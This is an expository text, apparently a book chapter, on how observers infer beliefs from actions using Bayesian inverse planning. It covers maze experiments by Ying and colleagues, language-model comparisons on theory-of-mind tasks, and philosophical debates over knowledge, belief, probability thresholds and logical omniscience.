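A Kripke model specifies which worlds Ann cannot rule out, so a report about her beliefs is either true or false in the model. An observer in the room doesn't have this information. She sees Ann walk past box 1 and has to judge from this whether "Ann believes the key is in box 1" is likely to be true.

The best-developed account of how people judge beliefs by behavior is the Bayesian theory of mind, which models an observer reasoning probabilistically from someone's actions to their goals and beliefs. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum and describe it as a special case of inverse planning. Planning works out what to do given a goal and some beliefs, and inverse planning works backward from what somebody did to the goals and beliefs that would have led them to do it.

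Any behaviour fits infinitely many combinations of goals and beliefs. Ann may walk past box 1 because she thinks it is empty, or because she thinks the key is in it and wants Bob to find it. An observer can narrow down the possibilities because she has some idea of which goals are common and assumes that people pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. Psychologists call this assumption the principle of rationality.

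### From beliefs to actions

The maze that Ying and colleagues used shows what each part of the model contains. A player walks through it to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, which open only with a key of the same colour, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. The observer sees the maze and the player, but she can't see into the boxes and doesn't know which gem the player wants. In the 2025 model of Ying and colleagues, the one that evaluates ELoT formulas, the observer takes the player's behaviour to come about like this:

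1. The player has a goal $g$, which is one of the four gems.
2. The maze is in some state $s$, which includes what is in each box.
3. The player starts with a belief $b$, made up of three equal shares of probability placed on possible states.
4. When the player sees into a box, she drops every state that conflicts with what she sees.
5. At each step, she tends to choose an action that serves her goal well, given her belief.

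Before the player moves, the observer assigns a prior probability to the goal, the state and the starting belief. All states that fit what the observer can see at the start are equally probable, and so are all the ways of placing the three shares.

Dropping states works like deleting worlds after an announcement. A player who was certain that the key was in box 3 and finds the box empty therefore has no states left, and a program needs an extra rule to handle this case.

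Actions are a matter of probability because people don't always take the best route. With $\hat{Q}_g(b,a)$ for the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ by starting with action $a$, the rule is:

$$P(a\mid b,g)\propto\exp\left(-\beta\,\hat{Q}_g(b,a)\right)$$

The higher the cost of an action, the less likely the player is to choose it. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly cost affects her choice. At $\beta=0$ she moves at random, and at high values she almost always takes the lowest-cost action.

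The expected number of steps depends on the belief. Suppose Ann stands in a corridor with box 1 two steps to her left and box 2 two steps to her right. She wants the key, and she gives box 1 a probability of 2/3 and box 2 a probability of 1/3. If her first step is to the left, she needs two steps in total when the key is in box 1 and four when it is in box 2, because she then has to come back. The average is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4=\tfrac{8}{3}$ steps. If her first step is to the right, the average is $\tfrac{10}{3}$. With $\beta=1$ she goes left about 66% of the time, and with $\beta=2.83$, the value that best fitted people's ratings in the maze, about 87% of the time.

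The average treats each path as if Ann already knew where the key was. This takes little computation, because the program can find the shortest path for each state once and reuse it for every belief. But the average gives no value to actions that only provide information, such as asking Bob.

### From actions back to beliefs

The observer then works backward from the player's actions to the player's goal and beliefs. She considers every combination of a goal, a state and a starting belief, and weights each by its prior probability. Each time the player acts, she multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of that action under that combination. This raises the weight of combinations that made the action likely relative to those that made it unlikely. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of each combination given the actions so far, called the posterior.

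Each combination includes a complete belief and a complete state, so a belief report is either true or false in it. The probability of the report is the total weight of the combinations where it is true. For "Ann believes the key is in box 1", only her belief matters. For "Ann knows the key is in box 1", the key must also be in box 1 in the state. The observer can't see into the box, so she may be sure that Ann is confident but still give "knows" a middling rating.

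The model also covers past beliefs. Ann's walk to box 3 is evidence about what she believed before she set out, so an observer who then sees her find the box empty can judge "Ann initially believed the key was in box 3" probable and "Ann believes the key is in box 3" false.

### A walk past box 1

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rating is calculated. Ann wants the key and is sure which of three boxes it is in, but the observer doesn't know which box she has in mind. Each of the three possible beliefs has a prior probability of 1/3. Ann then walks past box 1. The probability of this is 0.1 if she believes the key is in box 1, and 0.45 under each of the other two beliefs.

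For "Ann believes it is in box 1", Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of

$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 0.1}{\tfrac13\cdot 0.1+\tfrac13\cdot 0.45+\tfrac13\cdot 0.45}=0.10$$

Ying and colleagues also use another measure, the normalised likelihood. This is how well a statement explains the evidence, divided by the sum of that and how well its negation does. If Ann doesn't believe the key is in box 1, then she believes it is in box 2 or box 3, and either way the probability of her walk is 0.45. The normalised likelihood is therefore

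$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.45}=0.18$$

It equals the posterior probability the report would have if the observer had first considered the statement and its negation equally likely, whatever the statement was.

The choice between probability and normalised likelihood matters most for statements that are true in many cases. Before Ann moves, "Ann believes it is in box 1 or box 2" has probability 2/3, because it is true under two of the three beliefs she could have. Its normalised likelihood is 1/2, because there is no evidence for or against it.

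| Ann believes it is in … | Probability before she moves | Probability after | Normalised likelihood before | Normalised likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| box 2 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| box 1 or box 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The values in the last column can't be probabilities. Anyone who believes that the key is in box 2 also believes that it is in box 1 or box 2, so the longer report must be at least as probable as the shorter one. Yet its normalised likelihood is lower, because Ann's walk is evidence against box 1, one of the two boxes it covers. The measure tracks how strongly the evidence supports a report, which can differ from how likely the report is to be true.

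### Players who know what is in every box

In their 2024 experiment, Ying and colleagues tested which measure fits people's judgments better. They made 18 animated scenarios, each with two or three boxes and two English statements about the player's beliefs. Some statements were simple, such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1", and others contained "not", "and" or "or". The player knew what was in every box, but the people watching didn't. Each of 100 participants saw nine scenarios. At several points in each, they ticked the gems the player might be after and rated both statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"), with 4 meaning an even chance.

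In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which is needed for only one gem. People and the model both infer that this gem is the goal. The player also needs a blue key to reach it, so when the player walks straight past box 1, both give a lower rating to the statement "The player believes that there is a blue key in box 1".

The table gives the correlation between the average human ratings of the belief statements and the ratings from several models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

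| Observer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Full model, normalised likelihood | 0.92 |
| Full model, posterior with all states equally probable | 0.86 |
| Knows what is in every box and applies epistemic logic | 0.64 |
| Never updates on what the player does | 0.19 |
| Assumes that the player always moves closer to the gem, posterior | 0.19 |
| Assumes that the player always moves closer to the gem, normalised likelihood | 0.04 |

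The observer that assumes players move closer to the gem fails whenever a player has to move away from it to fetch a key. It also infers the goal poorly, with a correlation of 0.17 against 0.93 for the full model. Another baseline rated every statement false because nothing about the player's beliefs can be deduced from the rules alone, and constant ratings don't correlate with anything.

Ying and colleagues present the judgments of that constant observer, and of the one who knows the contents of the boxes, as what epistemic logic would conclude. This is slightly unfair to the logic, because its truth clauses don't cover evidence, and the full model uses them to evaluate each statement in each state. The baselines do show that people's ratings are graded and change as the player moves, which deduction from fixed premises cannot reproduce.

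The gap between 0.92 and 0.86 comes from statements like "box 1 or box 2", which are true in more states. Participants seemed to ignore this difference and to rate a statement highly only when the player's actions supported it. That makes sense as a rule for conversation, since someone who says that Ann believes something normally has a reason to think so.

### Players who can be wrong

In the 2025 experiment by Ying and colleagues, the players could be ignorant or mistaken. To get realistic language, the team first asked 42 people to watch some of the 20 scenarios and write sentences about what the player believed at the end and at the start. The team dropped eight writers who had not followed the instructions and about a third of the remaining sentences, which left 241 sentences about current beliefs and 228 about initial ones. The sentences include "may", "must", "unsure", comparisons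 of likelihood and claims about knowledge.

For each scenario, the team chose five statements about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs. Three in each set were plausible, and two had been written about a different scenario. Ninety-four people rated the statements about current beliefs, and another 104 rated those about initial beliefs. The model's observer translated each statement into an ELoT formula and scored it by its normalised likelihood.

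One scenario shows how much the ratings can depend on the player changing direction. The player first walks away from box 3, and people rate "The player believes that box 3 is empty" above the midpoint. When the player then opens box 2, finds nothing and turns back towards box 3, that rating falls. The rating of "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" also falls, but less, since the player may just have thought box 3 less promising than box 2. The rating rises for the claim that the player thinks a red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1, because the player is passing up box 1. The model's scores change in the same directions.

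| Model | All statements | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player doesn't plan, only moves closer to the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player's beliefs are always true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The observer model that assumes all the player's beliefs are true is the full model of 2024, which had reached 0.92 when that assumption held. It fell to 0.10 here because a player who knew what was in every box would have no reason to open an empty one. The model without planning does fairly well on current beliefs, probably because many of them follow from what the player has just seen in a box. It has almost no evidence about initial beliefs, which an observer can infer only from the player's route.

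Ying and colleagues tuned the belief thresholds and $\beta$ to the same ratings they used to measure the fit, which inflates the model's measured fit. The effect is limited, though, because the correlation was still 0.71 with the thresholds that gave the worst fit they could find. It rose to 0.81 with hand-checked formulas in place of the automatic translations.

The normalised likelihood had a smaller advantage in this experiment. With the hand-checked formulas, it scored 0.81 and the ordinary posterior scored 0.78. Nearly all of the difference came from initial beliefs, where the scores were 0.80 and 0.71. For current beliefs, the posterior was marginally ahead. This fits the explanation that people leave out their priors, because priors make little difference once the player has looked into a box.

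In a further test, the model scored each of the 469 sentences in the scenario it was written for and in one or two others with the same map but a different route. It gave the right scenario the higher score for 71% of the sentences about current beliefs and 70% of those about initial beliefs, compared with 59% and 38% for GPT-4o. Ties counted as errors, and many of the model's errors were on sentences that suit both routes, so its figures understate how well it tells the routes apart.

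### Which belief to mention

A report can be well supported and still be a strange thing to say. If Ann is turning a fruit basket upside down, she surely believes the basket exists, but nobody would explain her behaviour by saying so. In a follow-up with the same maze, Ying and colleagues showed 41 people three plausible statements per scenario and asked them to rank the statements by how likely they would be to give each as a description.

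Three quantities from the Bayesian model could predict the ranking. Accuracy is the probability that the statement is true, again with an even prior. Informativity is how much a listener would learn from the statement if they could see the maze but hadn't drawn conclusions from the player's route. To measure causal relevance, the program intervenes on the model. It sets the belief to false and computes how likely the player would be to act differently, then sets it to true and computes how likely she would be to act as she did. It also discounts beliefs she was bound to hold anyway.

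A player has found box 2 empty and is now walking to box 1. "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" has high causal relevance, since without that belief she would probably go elsewhere. "The player believes that box 2 is empty" is almost certainly true, but she would believe it wherever she went next.

People's rankings had a correlation of 0.36 with accuracy alone, 0.43 with informativity alone and 0.68 with the two together. Causal relevance alone reached 0.81, and adding the other two raised this only to 0.82. This suggests that, among beliefs a person probably has, speakers pick out the ones that affected what she did. The experiment could not show that people don't care about truth, because all the statements were plausible.

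### Newer language models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at some of these judgements. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 two-choice questions about videos of people searching for objects at home. Half are about what the person believes, and half are about what they are looking for.

| System | Belief questions | Goal questions | Average |
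|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0% | 49.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with inverse planning | 99.7% | 91.3% | 95.5% |

GPT-5.4 answers questions about beliefs as well as people do, but it does no better than chance on questions about goals. This is probably because tracking what a person has seen is often enough to answer a belief question, while a goal question requires inferring what the person wants from their actions.

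For each person, the system in the bottom row, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate store of the events they saw, heard or took part in, with a note of how they learned of each. A language model scores how well each candidate belief or goal explains the person's behaviour, using only that person's store, and a program combines the scores by Bayesian inference. In a test with GPT-4o where objects moved without the person seeing, accuracy on belief questions was 22% without the stores and 99% with them.

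Each of these questions has one correct answer, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4's ratings would rise and fall with people's in the maze. A model can answer correctly and still disagree with people. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave nearly perfect answers on a false-belief task that asks for a probability for each of several containers. Human adults in Birch and Bloom's earlier study of the same task did worse when they knew where the object really was, because that knowledge biased their estimates of what somebody else believed. A model of human raters would have to reproduce this error.

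### The price of another layer

So far we have considered only one player's beliefs about boxes. To judge "Bob thinks Ann believes the key is in box 1", the observer must infer a belief about a belief, and weighing every combination soon becomes impractical.

With three boxes, Bob already had 4,960 possible beliefs about the key and Ann's view of it. In general, for $n$ states and $k$ equal shares, the number of possible beliefs is

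$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}$$

With four states and three shares, there are $\binom{6}{3}=20$ possible beliefs. With four possible goals as well, the observer has $4\times4\times20=320$ combinations of goal, state and belief to weigh. If the player is Bob, and he also has beliefs about Ann's belief, he spreads his three shares over $4\times20=80$ pairs of a state and a belief of hers, which he can do in $\binom{82}{3}=88{,}560$ ways. The observer then has at least 1.4 million combinations to weigh.

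The 2025 scenarios of Ying and colleagues had between 120 and 5,940 combinations, as the formula gives for three and nine states with four goals. On a laptop, the computation took 0.1 seconds per action for the smallest scenario and up to 20 seconds for the largest. At the largest scenario's time per combination, 1.4 million combinations would take more than an hour for each step Bob takes. With nine states, Bob would have about 547 million possible beliefs.

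Much of this work is wasted, because people hardly consider millions of possible beliefs when they wonder what Bob thinks of Ann. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a few candidates for each unknown, such as what Bob saw or believes. The language model also estimates how probable each candidate makes the next one in the chain, and a program deletes the unlikely candidates and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. For nested questions, the state that Bob is uncertain about includes Ann's goal and her belief one level down, as in the 80 pairs, but the calculation uses only a few of them. The result is approximate, and a belief that the language model doesn't propose can never be the answer.

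### Models for new situations

The maze model also takes a lot of human labour, because Ying and colleagues had to write down how doors, keys and boxes work and how much each step counts against a plan. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, call this reliance on hand-written assumptions the main weakness of inverse planning, since such assumptions seldom hold outside controlled settings.

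AutoToM reduces the manual work by choosing the model automatically. It starts with a few unknowns and the latest moment in the story. If the answer is still uncertain, it tries adding an unknown, such as the person's goal, and then earlier moments. It keeps an addition only if the drop in uncertainty is larger than a fixed penalty for complexity. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, AutoToM with GPT-4o answered 83% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, while GPT-4o alone answered 44%. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model instead reads a description of the situation and writes the numbers that define the agent model, such as which beliefs are likely at the start, but the assumption that people act efficiently stays fixed.

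Doering and colleagues train a neural network instead. In their simulation, pedestrians walk between 24 places, and some wrongly believe that a place is closed. The network compares a pedestrian's usual trips with recent ones. If someone who often went to a place has stopped going, this is evidence that they believe it is closed. One can then change the inferred belief by hand and see which destination the network predicts. But the training data included each pedestrian's actual beliefs, which are known only for simulated people. Doering and colleagues still use a Bayesian inverse planner as an approximate upper limit on how well destinations can be predicted, because their pedestrians take nearly the shortest path.

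The approach extends beyond mazes where researchers have written suitable assumptions. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people saw how somebody began to move some blocks and judged which of two arrangements that person was aiming for, or saw the arrangements before and after and judged which action had come first. An inverse-planning model that includes the agent's body correlated with their judgements at 0.88. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds the relationship between two people to inverse planning, because it changes what an action reveals about goals and costs. Standard tests leave the relationship out, even for actions that people often do around others, such as fetching food.

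### Where the belief came from

All of these models need a starting point for the player's beliefs. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella object that Bayesian models generally take belief states as given, when the real task is to work out how a person came to have them. The objection is only partly right for the maze model, in which the observer infers beliefs and the player's beliefs change with what she sees. But the model treats every starting belief as equally probable, and it cannot represent that a friend told the player to try box 2.

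Gurney and Marsella use the example of a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside it. If she has only read the label, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend has told her that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she believes her friend, even though she read the label last. If she has never come across the bag, she has no belief about it, which is different from having a false one.

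In their proposal, the observer builds a small graph for the occasion. Its nodes are people, things and possible situations, and its links record who has been exposed to what, who trusts whom and who believes what. Each person has an ordered history of what they have encountered. The observer then proceeds as follows:

1. She proposes a belief for Sam that is consistent with Sam's history.
2. She gives it a score $f$ between 0 and 1 for how well it explains Sam's behaviour.
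3. She updates her overall confidence, for example by the formula $C=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots$ over all proposals so far.
4. She stops when her confidence is high enough or when she has reached the limit of her capacity, and adopts the proposal with the best score. If her confidence is too low at that point, she rejects the account altogether.

A rejected account leaves a trace that fades but never disappears. The next time the observer thinks about that person, the trace lowers the weight of the links the account relied on.

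The observer adopts a single belief, whereas a Bayesian observer keeps a probability for every candidate. The confidence score can be high even when the observer barely favours one proposal over another. For example, if two rival proposals score 0.6 and 0.7, the formula gives 0.88. Gurney and Marsella accept this and interpret the number as confidence that Sam's behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen belief is right.

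Nested attributions form a tree, in which Ann's picture of Bob may contain Bob's picture of Ann. Each further level has access to less information. The depth can't exceed what the observer can handle or what she thinks the other person can handle, whichever is lower. This assumed limit keeps the number of possible beliefs from growing explosively. The proposal comes with a working program but no data from human participants, so it doesn't show whether people stop for that reason. It also leaves open how to compute the score $f$, which the Bayesian models specify.

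Gurney and Marsella suggest that their method could supply the beliefs from which a Bayesian model then infers goals. The toy case shows the effect of such a starting point. Suppose a friend whom Ann trusts told her that the key is in box 1, so the observer starts with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three beliefs. After Ann walks past box 1, the posterior probability that she believes the key is there is $0.08/0.17$, or 0.47, instead of 0.10. The normalised likelihood is still 0.18, because it leaves out the prior and therefore what the observer knew about the friend. Few people would ignore such a fact, but the maze experiments could not test this, because the raters never learned what anyone had told the player.

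## Where ordinary speakers depart from the logic

The 2025 maze model agreed well with its raters overall, but not on every kind of sentence. Ying and colleagues used hand-checked formulas to calculate a separate correlation for each kind. Most were between 0.76 and 0.89. These were for sentences with "might" or "must", sentences with "likely", compound sentences, and claims about what the player currently knows. The correlation was only 0.31 for claims about what the player *initially* knew, such as "The player initially knew that the red key was in box 3".

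That gap comes from how ELoT defines knowledge. Other disagreements concern assumptions that epistemic logic itself makes about inference and about knowing one's own mind.

### Confident, right, and still not knowing

In one scenario, the player walks straight past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3 without having opened any box. People gave ratings above the midpoint to the claim that she doesn't know where a red key is, and to the claim that at the start she didn't know what colour of key box 3 held. The model rated both claims below the midpoint.

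In ELoT, the player knows something if she believes it and it is true. Her route suggests a firm belief about box 3, and she may well be right, so the model assigns a low probability to ignorance. The raters seem to have reasoned that she can't know because she hasn't looked. Ying and colleagues conclude that people expect knowledge to have some justification, such as direct perception.

This probably also explains the high correlation for current knowledge. By the later points in a scenario, the player has usually opened a box or two, and she has seen whatever she truly believes about those boxes. The figure of 0.31 is rough, because only 20 of the 228 sentences people wrote about initial beliefs made claims about knowledge or ignorance. But this was also the only kind of sentence on which GPT-4o did better than the model, with a correlation of 0.51.

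Most philosophers agree with the raters. Suppose a stranger who is only guessing tells Bob the key is in box 1, and it happens to be there. Bob's belief is true, but few people would say he knows. The traditional definition of knowledge therefore adds that the belief must be justified. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that justified true belief is not enough either. If the stranger had seemed reliable, Bob would have had good reason to believe him but would still have been right only by luck.

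Epistemic logic avoids the problem because it does not define knowledge as true belief. Suppose the player's belief relation leaves open only the world where the red key is in box 3, and her knowledge relation leaves open every world that fits what she has seen. Before she opens a box, $B$ is true of "the red key is in box 3" and $K$ is false, even if the key is there. So the raters agree with Hintikka's clause for knowledge rather than ELoT's definition. Requiring that the player's observations support the belief could repair the definition, but the requirement must allow for inference, since a player who has found two of three boxes empty can know the key is in the third without having seen it.

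### Knowing without believing

In both ELoT and the traditional definition, knowing something entails believing it. In epistemic logic this is the bridge axiom, $K_a\varphi\rightarrow B_a\varphi$. Philosophers have often treated it as obvious, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, found that many people do not.

Their best-known story adapts an example that Colin Radford published in 1966. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When she reaches the question about that date, the teacher announces that one minute is left, and Kate panics. She can't recall the date, so she decides to guess and writes "1603", which is right. Does she know that Elizabeth died in 1603, and does she believe it?

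Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested five such stories on passers-by at a university campus. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, and thirty people answered each version.

| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate guesses the right date in an exam | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, lost in his music, drives towards a bridge he has read is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has seen proof that athletes are equally good students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
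| Jamie, after a horror film about aliens in taps, screams when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Tim has overwhelming evidence that his wife is cheating and insists that she isn't | 87% | 67% |

The differences for Kate, Juliet and Jamie were statistically significant, and the other two went in the same direction. In a control version Kate wrote the wrong date, 1613, and 27% said she believed it. This makes it less likely that people avoided saying the original Kate "believes" merely because "knows" was the better word for her. Of forty other people asked in the abstract, 21 said someone can know that something is true without believing it.

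Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the results with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity, like being able to juggle, and believing is a tendency. On this view, Kate has the date stored and could use it, but at that moment she isn't disposed to assert it or rely on it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and also concludes that philosophers should not take the bridge from knowledge to belief for granted.

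Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, defended the bridge by distinguishing two senses of "believe". An occurrent belief is a thought someone consciously endorses, and a dispositional belief is information available to the mind. Only the dispositional sense can matter for knowledge, since people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even while asleep. On this view, Kate still believes the date, but her panic masks the belief, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when someone hits it.

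They first repeated Kate's story but asked each participant both questions. About half said that she knew but did not believe, which confirmed the effect. Then they tried to bring out the dispositional sense of belief. In one version of the question, they explained that believing the date meant having it stored in memory, even if one could not retrieve it. In another, they kept the plain question but added another student, Dave, who had studied just as hard and was sleeping through the exam. Participants first had to say whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said that he did.

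| Question about Kate's belief | People | Knows and believes | Knows, does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain "believe" | 35 | 29% | 51% |
| "Believe", with the sense spelled out | 46 | 61% | 20% |
| Plain "believe", after the question about Dave | 53 | 47% | 19% |

The version that spells out the sense is weak evidence, because it defines belief as stored information, which is nearly what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel mean by knowledge. The version with Dave is better evidence, since it doesn't change the question and still cuts the share who ascribe knowledge without belief from a half to a fifth. Jamie's story gave similar results. In Juliet's case, Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of her prejudice was leading more people to ascribe knowledge to her. They replaced her with a professor who thinks it is Saturday but absent-mindedly acts as if it were Wednesday, and the share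 who ascribed knowledge fell from 76% to 51%.

A Kripke model can accommodate this by giving each agent two belief relations, one occurrent and one dispositional. When Kate panics, many dates are compatible with her occurrent beliefs, but only 1603 is compatible with her dispositional beliefs. The bridge then holds for the dispositional operator but not the occurrent one. The logic can't treat the English word "believes" as a single $B_a$, because people judge the same sentence about Kate differently after a question about a sleeping student.

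### Does knowledge come before belief?

Phillips and colleagues posed a more radical challenge in 2021, arguing that people do not work out what someone knows by first working out what they believe. Much of their evidence is about speed and development. In one experiment, participants read short stories and decided whether a character "knows" or "thinks" something. They were faster with "knows", in both English and French. In other experiments, people's judgements of what a character believed did not predict their judgements of what the character knew, once the researchers had accounted for other factors, such as whether the claim was true.

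Young children show a similar order. In one task, a child sees a toy dog in a drawer and then has to say whether Polly, who has never looked inside, knows what is in it. Children pass this task a few months before they pass false-belief tasks such as the Sally and Anne story.

Antilici replies in *Knowledge First* that a child can have a concept and still fail a test of it. Three-year-olds asked where Sally will look for her marble may think the question is where she will *have to* look to find it. When experimenters asked where she would look *first*, most three-year-olds answered correctly. With other simplifications, children of two and a half succeeded.

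Antilici makes the same point about lucky true beliefs. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out, considers another cupboard, and puts it back. Four- to six-year-olds often fail to predict that he will look in the right cupboard, although three-year-olds and ten-year-olds do well. The children who fail may find the question so trivial that they suspect a trick, rather than understanding knowledge but not mere true belief. Four- and six-year-olds answered correctly when the story also contained somebody with a false belief, which made the question worth asking.

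These findings do not determine the truth conditions of "knows". People may recognise knowledge quickly and without thinking about belief even if everyone who knows something also believes it, just as they can recognise a square at a glance without counting its sides. But the reaction times fit badly with ELoT's definition if it is read as describing the steps people go through. Epistemic logic does not imply that people consider belief when they judge knowledge, because its clause for $K$ does not mention belief.

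### Thresholds that move

ELoT gives "might", "believes" and "unsure" one fixed threshold each, but raters seemed to adjust the thresholds to the context. In one scenario, the player heads for box 3 and passes up the other boxes, which suggests confidence. People still gave a high rating to "The player is unsure which box has a key". Ying and colleagues suggest that raters had raised the threshold for "unsure", so that somebody could think box 3 quite likely and still be unsure. In the same scenario, people seem to have lowered the thresholds for "may" and "might", so that even remote possibilities counted.

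Everyday talk works in much the same way. If Bob is deciding which box to open, "it might be in box 3" suggests that box 3 is worth opening. If he is about to throw box 3 into the sea, a one-in-fifty chance is enough to make the same sentence true and important.

Raters also avoided the ends of the scale more than the model did. Making the model's players act more randomly, which spreads out its inferences, did not fix this and worsened the fit. Raters may have hedged because they were unsure what a speaker's threshold is, even when they were fairly sure what the player thinks. The maze model can represent such effects only coarsely, since its beliefs come in thirds. If the threshold is just above 2/3, a player with two shares on box 3 counts as "unsure", but a player with all three there does not count as "unsure" under any threshold.

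### Two beliefs without their conjunction

Any threshold below 1, fixed or not, conflicts with the possible-worlds clause. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.8 to the key being in box 1 and 0.8 to Ann having gone home, and treats the two as independent.

| Key in box 1 | Ann has gone home | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.64 |
| yes | no | 0.16 |
| no | yes | 0.16 |
| no | no | 0.04 |

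With a threshold of 0.75, Bob believes that the key is in box 1 and believes that Ann has gone home, but he does not believe their conjunction, because it has a probability of 0.64. This can't happen in a Kripke model, where belief is closed under conjunction. If $p$ and $q$ are each true at every world his beliefs leave open, then so is $p\wedge q$.

The threshold may not be wrong here. If ten independent propositions each have probability 0.8, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.11. A careful author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, which philosophers call the paradox of the preface. Closure under conjunction would require her to believe that the book contains no mistakes.

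Setting the threshold at 1 restores closure, but then people believe hardly anything. Hannes Leitgeb instead proposed a threshold that depends on the probabilities. On his proposal, Bob believes whatever is true throughout the smallest set of worlds in which each world is more probable than all the worlds outside the set put together. In the table, the top world forms this set by itself, because its probability of 0.64 is more than the remaining 0.36. Bob therefore believes both propositions and their conjunction. In effect, his threshold has dropped to 0.64, and closure holds because a proposition can reach 0.64 only if it is true at the top world.

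The repair makes belief sensitive to small changes in probability. If Bob gives each proposition 0.7, the four worlds have probabilities 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. The most probable world is no longer more probable than the rest together, so the smallest set that qualifies contains the top three worlds. The effective threshold rises to 0.91, and Bob believes only that the key is in box 1 or Ann has gone home. Ordinary speakers probably don't change their reports so abruptly.

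### How strong is "believe"?

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argued in 2016 that the ordinary notion of belief is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose. On their view, believing something takes little more than thinking it likely, which isn't enough to entitle someone to assert it. "I think the key is in box 1, but I'm not sure" sounds natural, whereas "The key is in box 1, but I'm not sure it is" sounds odd.

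Some defenders of weak belief go further and allow belief at low probabilities. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.45 to the key being in box 1, 0.28 to box 2 and 0.27 to box 3. If asked where he thinks the key is, he will naturally say "box 1". But he gives a probability of 0.55 to its *not* being in box 1, and he is unlikely to say he thinks it isn't there. No probability threshold for belief can produce this pattern, since any threshold low enough to admit 0.45 also admits 0.55. Belief would have to be something like the best guess among the answers to a question.

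"Bob doesn't think the key is in box 1" usually conveys that he thinks it is somewhere else, although $\neg B_b p$ does not imply $B_b\neg p$. Linguists call this inference neg-raising. "Bob isn't certain that it's in box 1" doesn't support a similar inference, and Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre treat neg-raising as a test for weak attitudes such as belief.

Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that English has several ordinary expressions for attributing belief besides "think" and "believe", and that they all fail both tests the argument relies on. So even if the two verbs are weak, the ordinary concept of belief need not be. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* objects instead that defenders of weak belief run into trouble with beliefs in conditionals.

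Responses to the exam story suggest that "believe" and "think" may not be equally strong. While 37% of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's respondents said that Kate believed Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said that she *thought* so. In an independent replication, 50% said that she thought so. Some people may take "thought" to mean "guessed", and a notation that translates both verbs by one operator, as $B_a$ and ELoT's `believes` do, would not capture this difference.

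### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose Ann reads the number 8051 on the key's tag. Does she know that the number on the tag is not prime? It isn't, because 8051 is 83 times 97, but most people would say that she doesn't know this unless she has worked it out. Epistemic logic implies that she does. Besides axiom K, the derivation needs the necessitation rule, which says that if $\varphi$ is a logical truth then so is $K_a\varphi$. Suppose that $\psi$ follows logically from $\varphi$:

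1. $\varphi\rightarrow\psi$ is a logical truth.
2. $K_a(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)$, by necessitation.
3. $K_a(\varphi\rightarrow\psi)\rightarrow(K_a\varphi\rightarrow K_a\psi)$, by axiom K.
4. $K_a\varphi\rightarrow K_a\psi$, from lines 2 and 3.

So agents know every consequence of whatever they know. This is logical omniscience. No condition on the accessibility relation removes it. (For the tag, the facts of arithmetic have to hold at every world.)

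The maze raters fell short of the ideal too, though in their own reasoning about the player. In one scenario, the player's route showed that she needed a red key and which box she tried first to find it. Raters could therefore rule out the claim that she initially thought a red key was most likely in some other box. The model rated that claim at zero, while people rated it low at first and then higher. Ying and colleagues think that people did not put the steps together. This result concerns what raters infer, and a separate test would be needed to find out what they think the player can infer.

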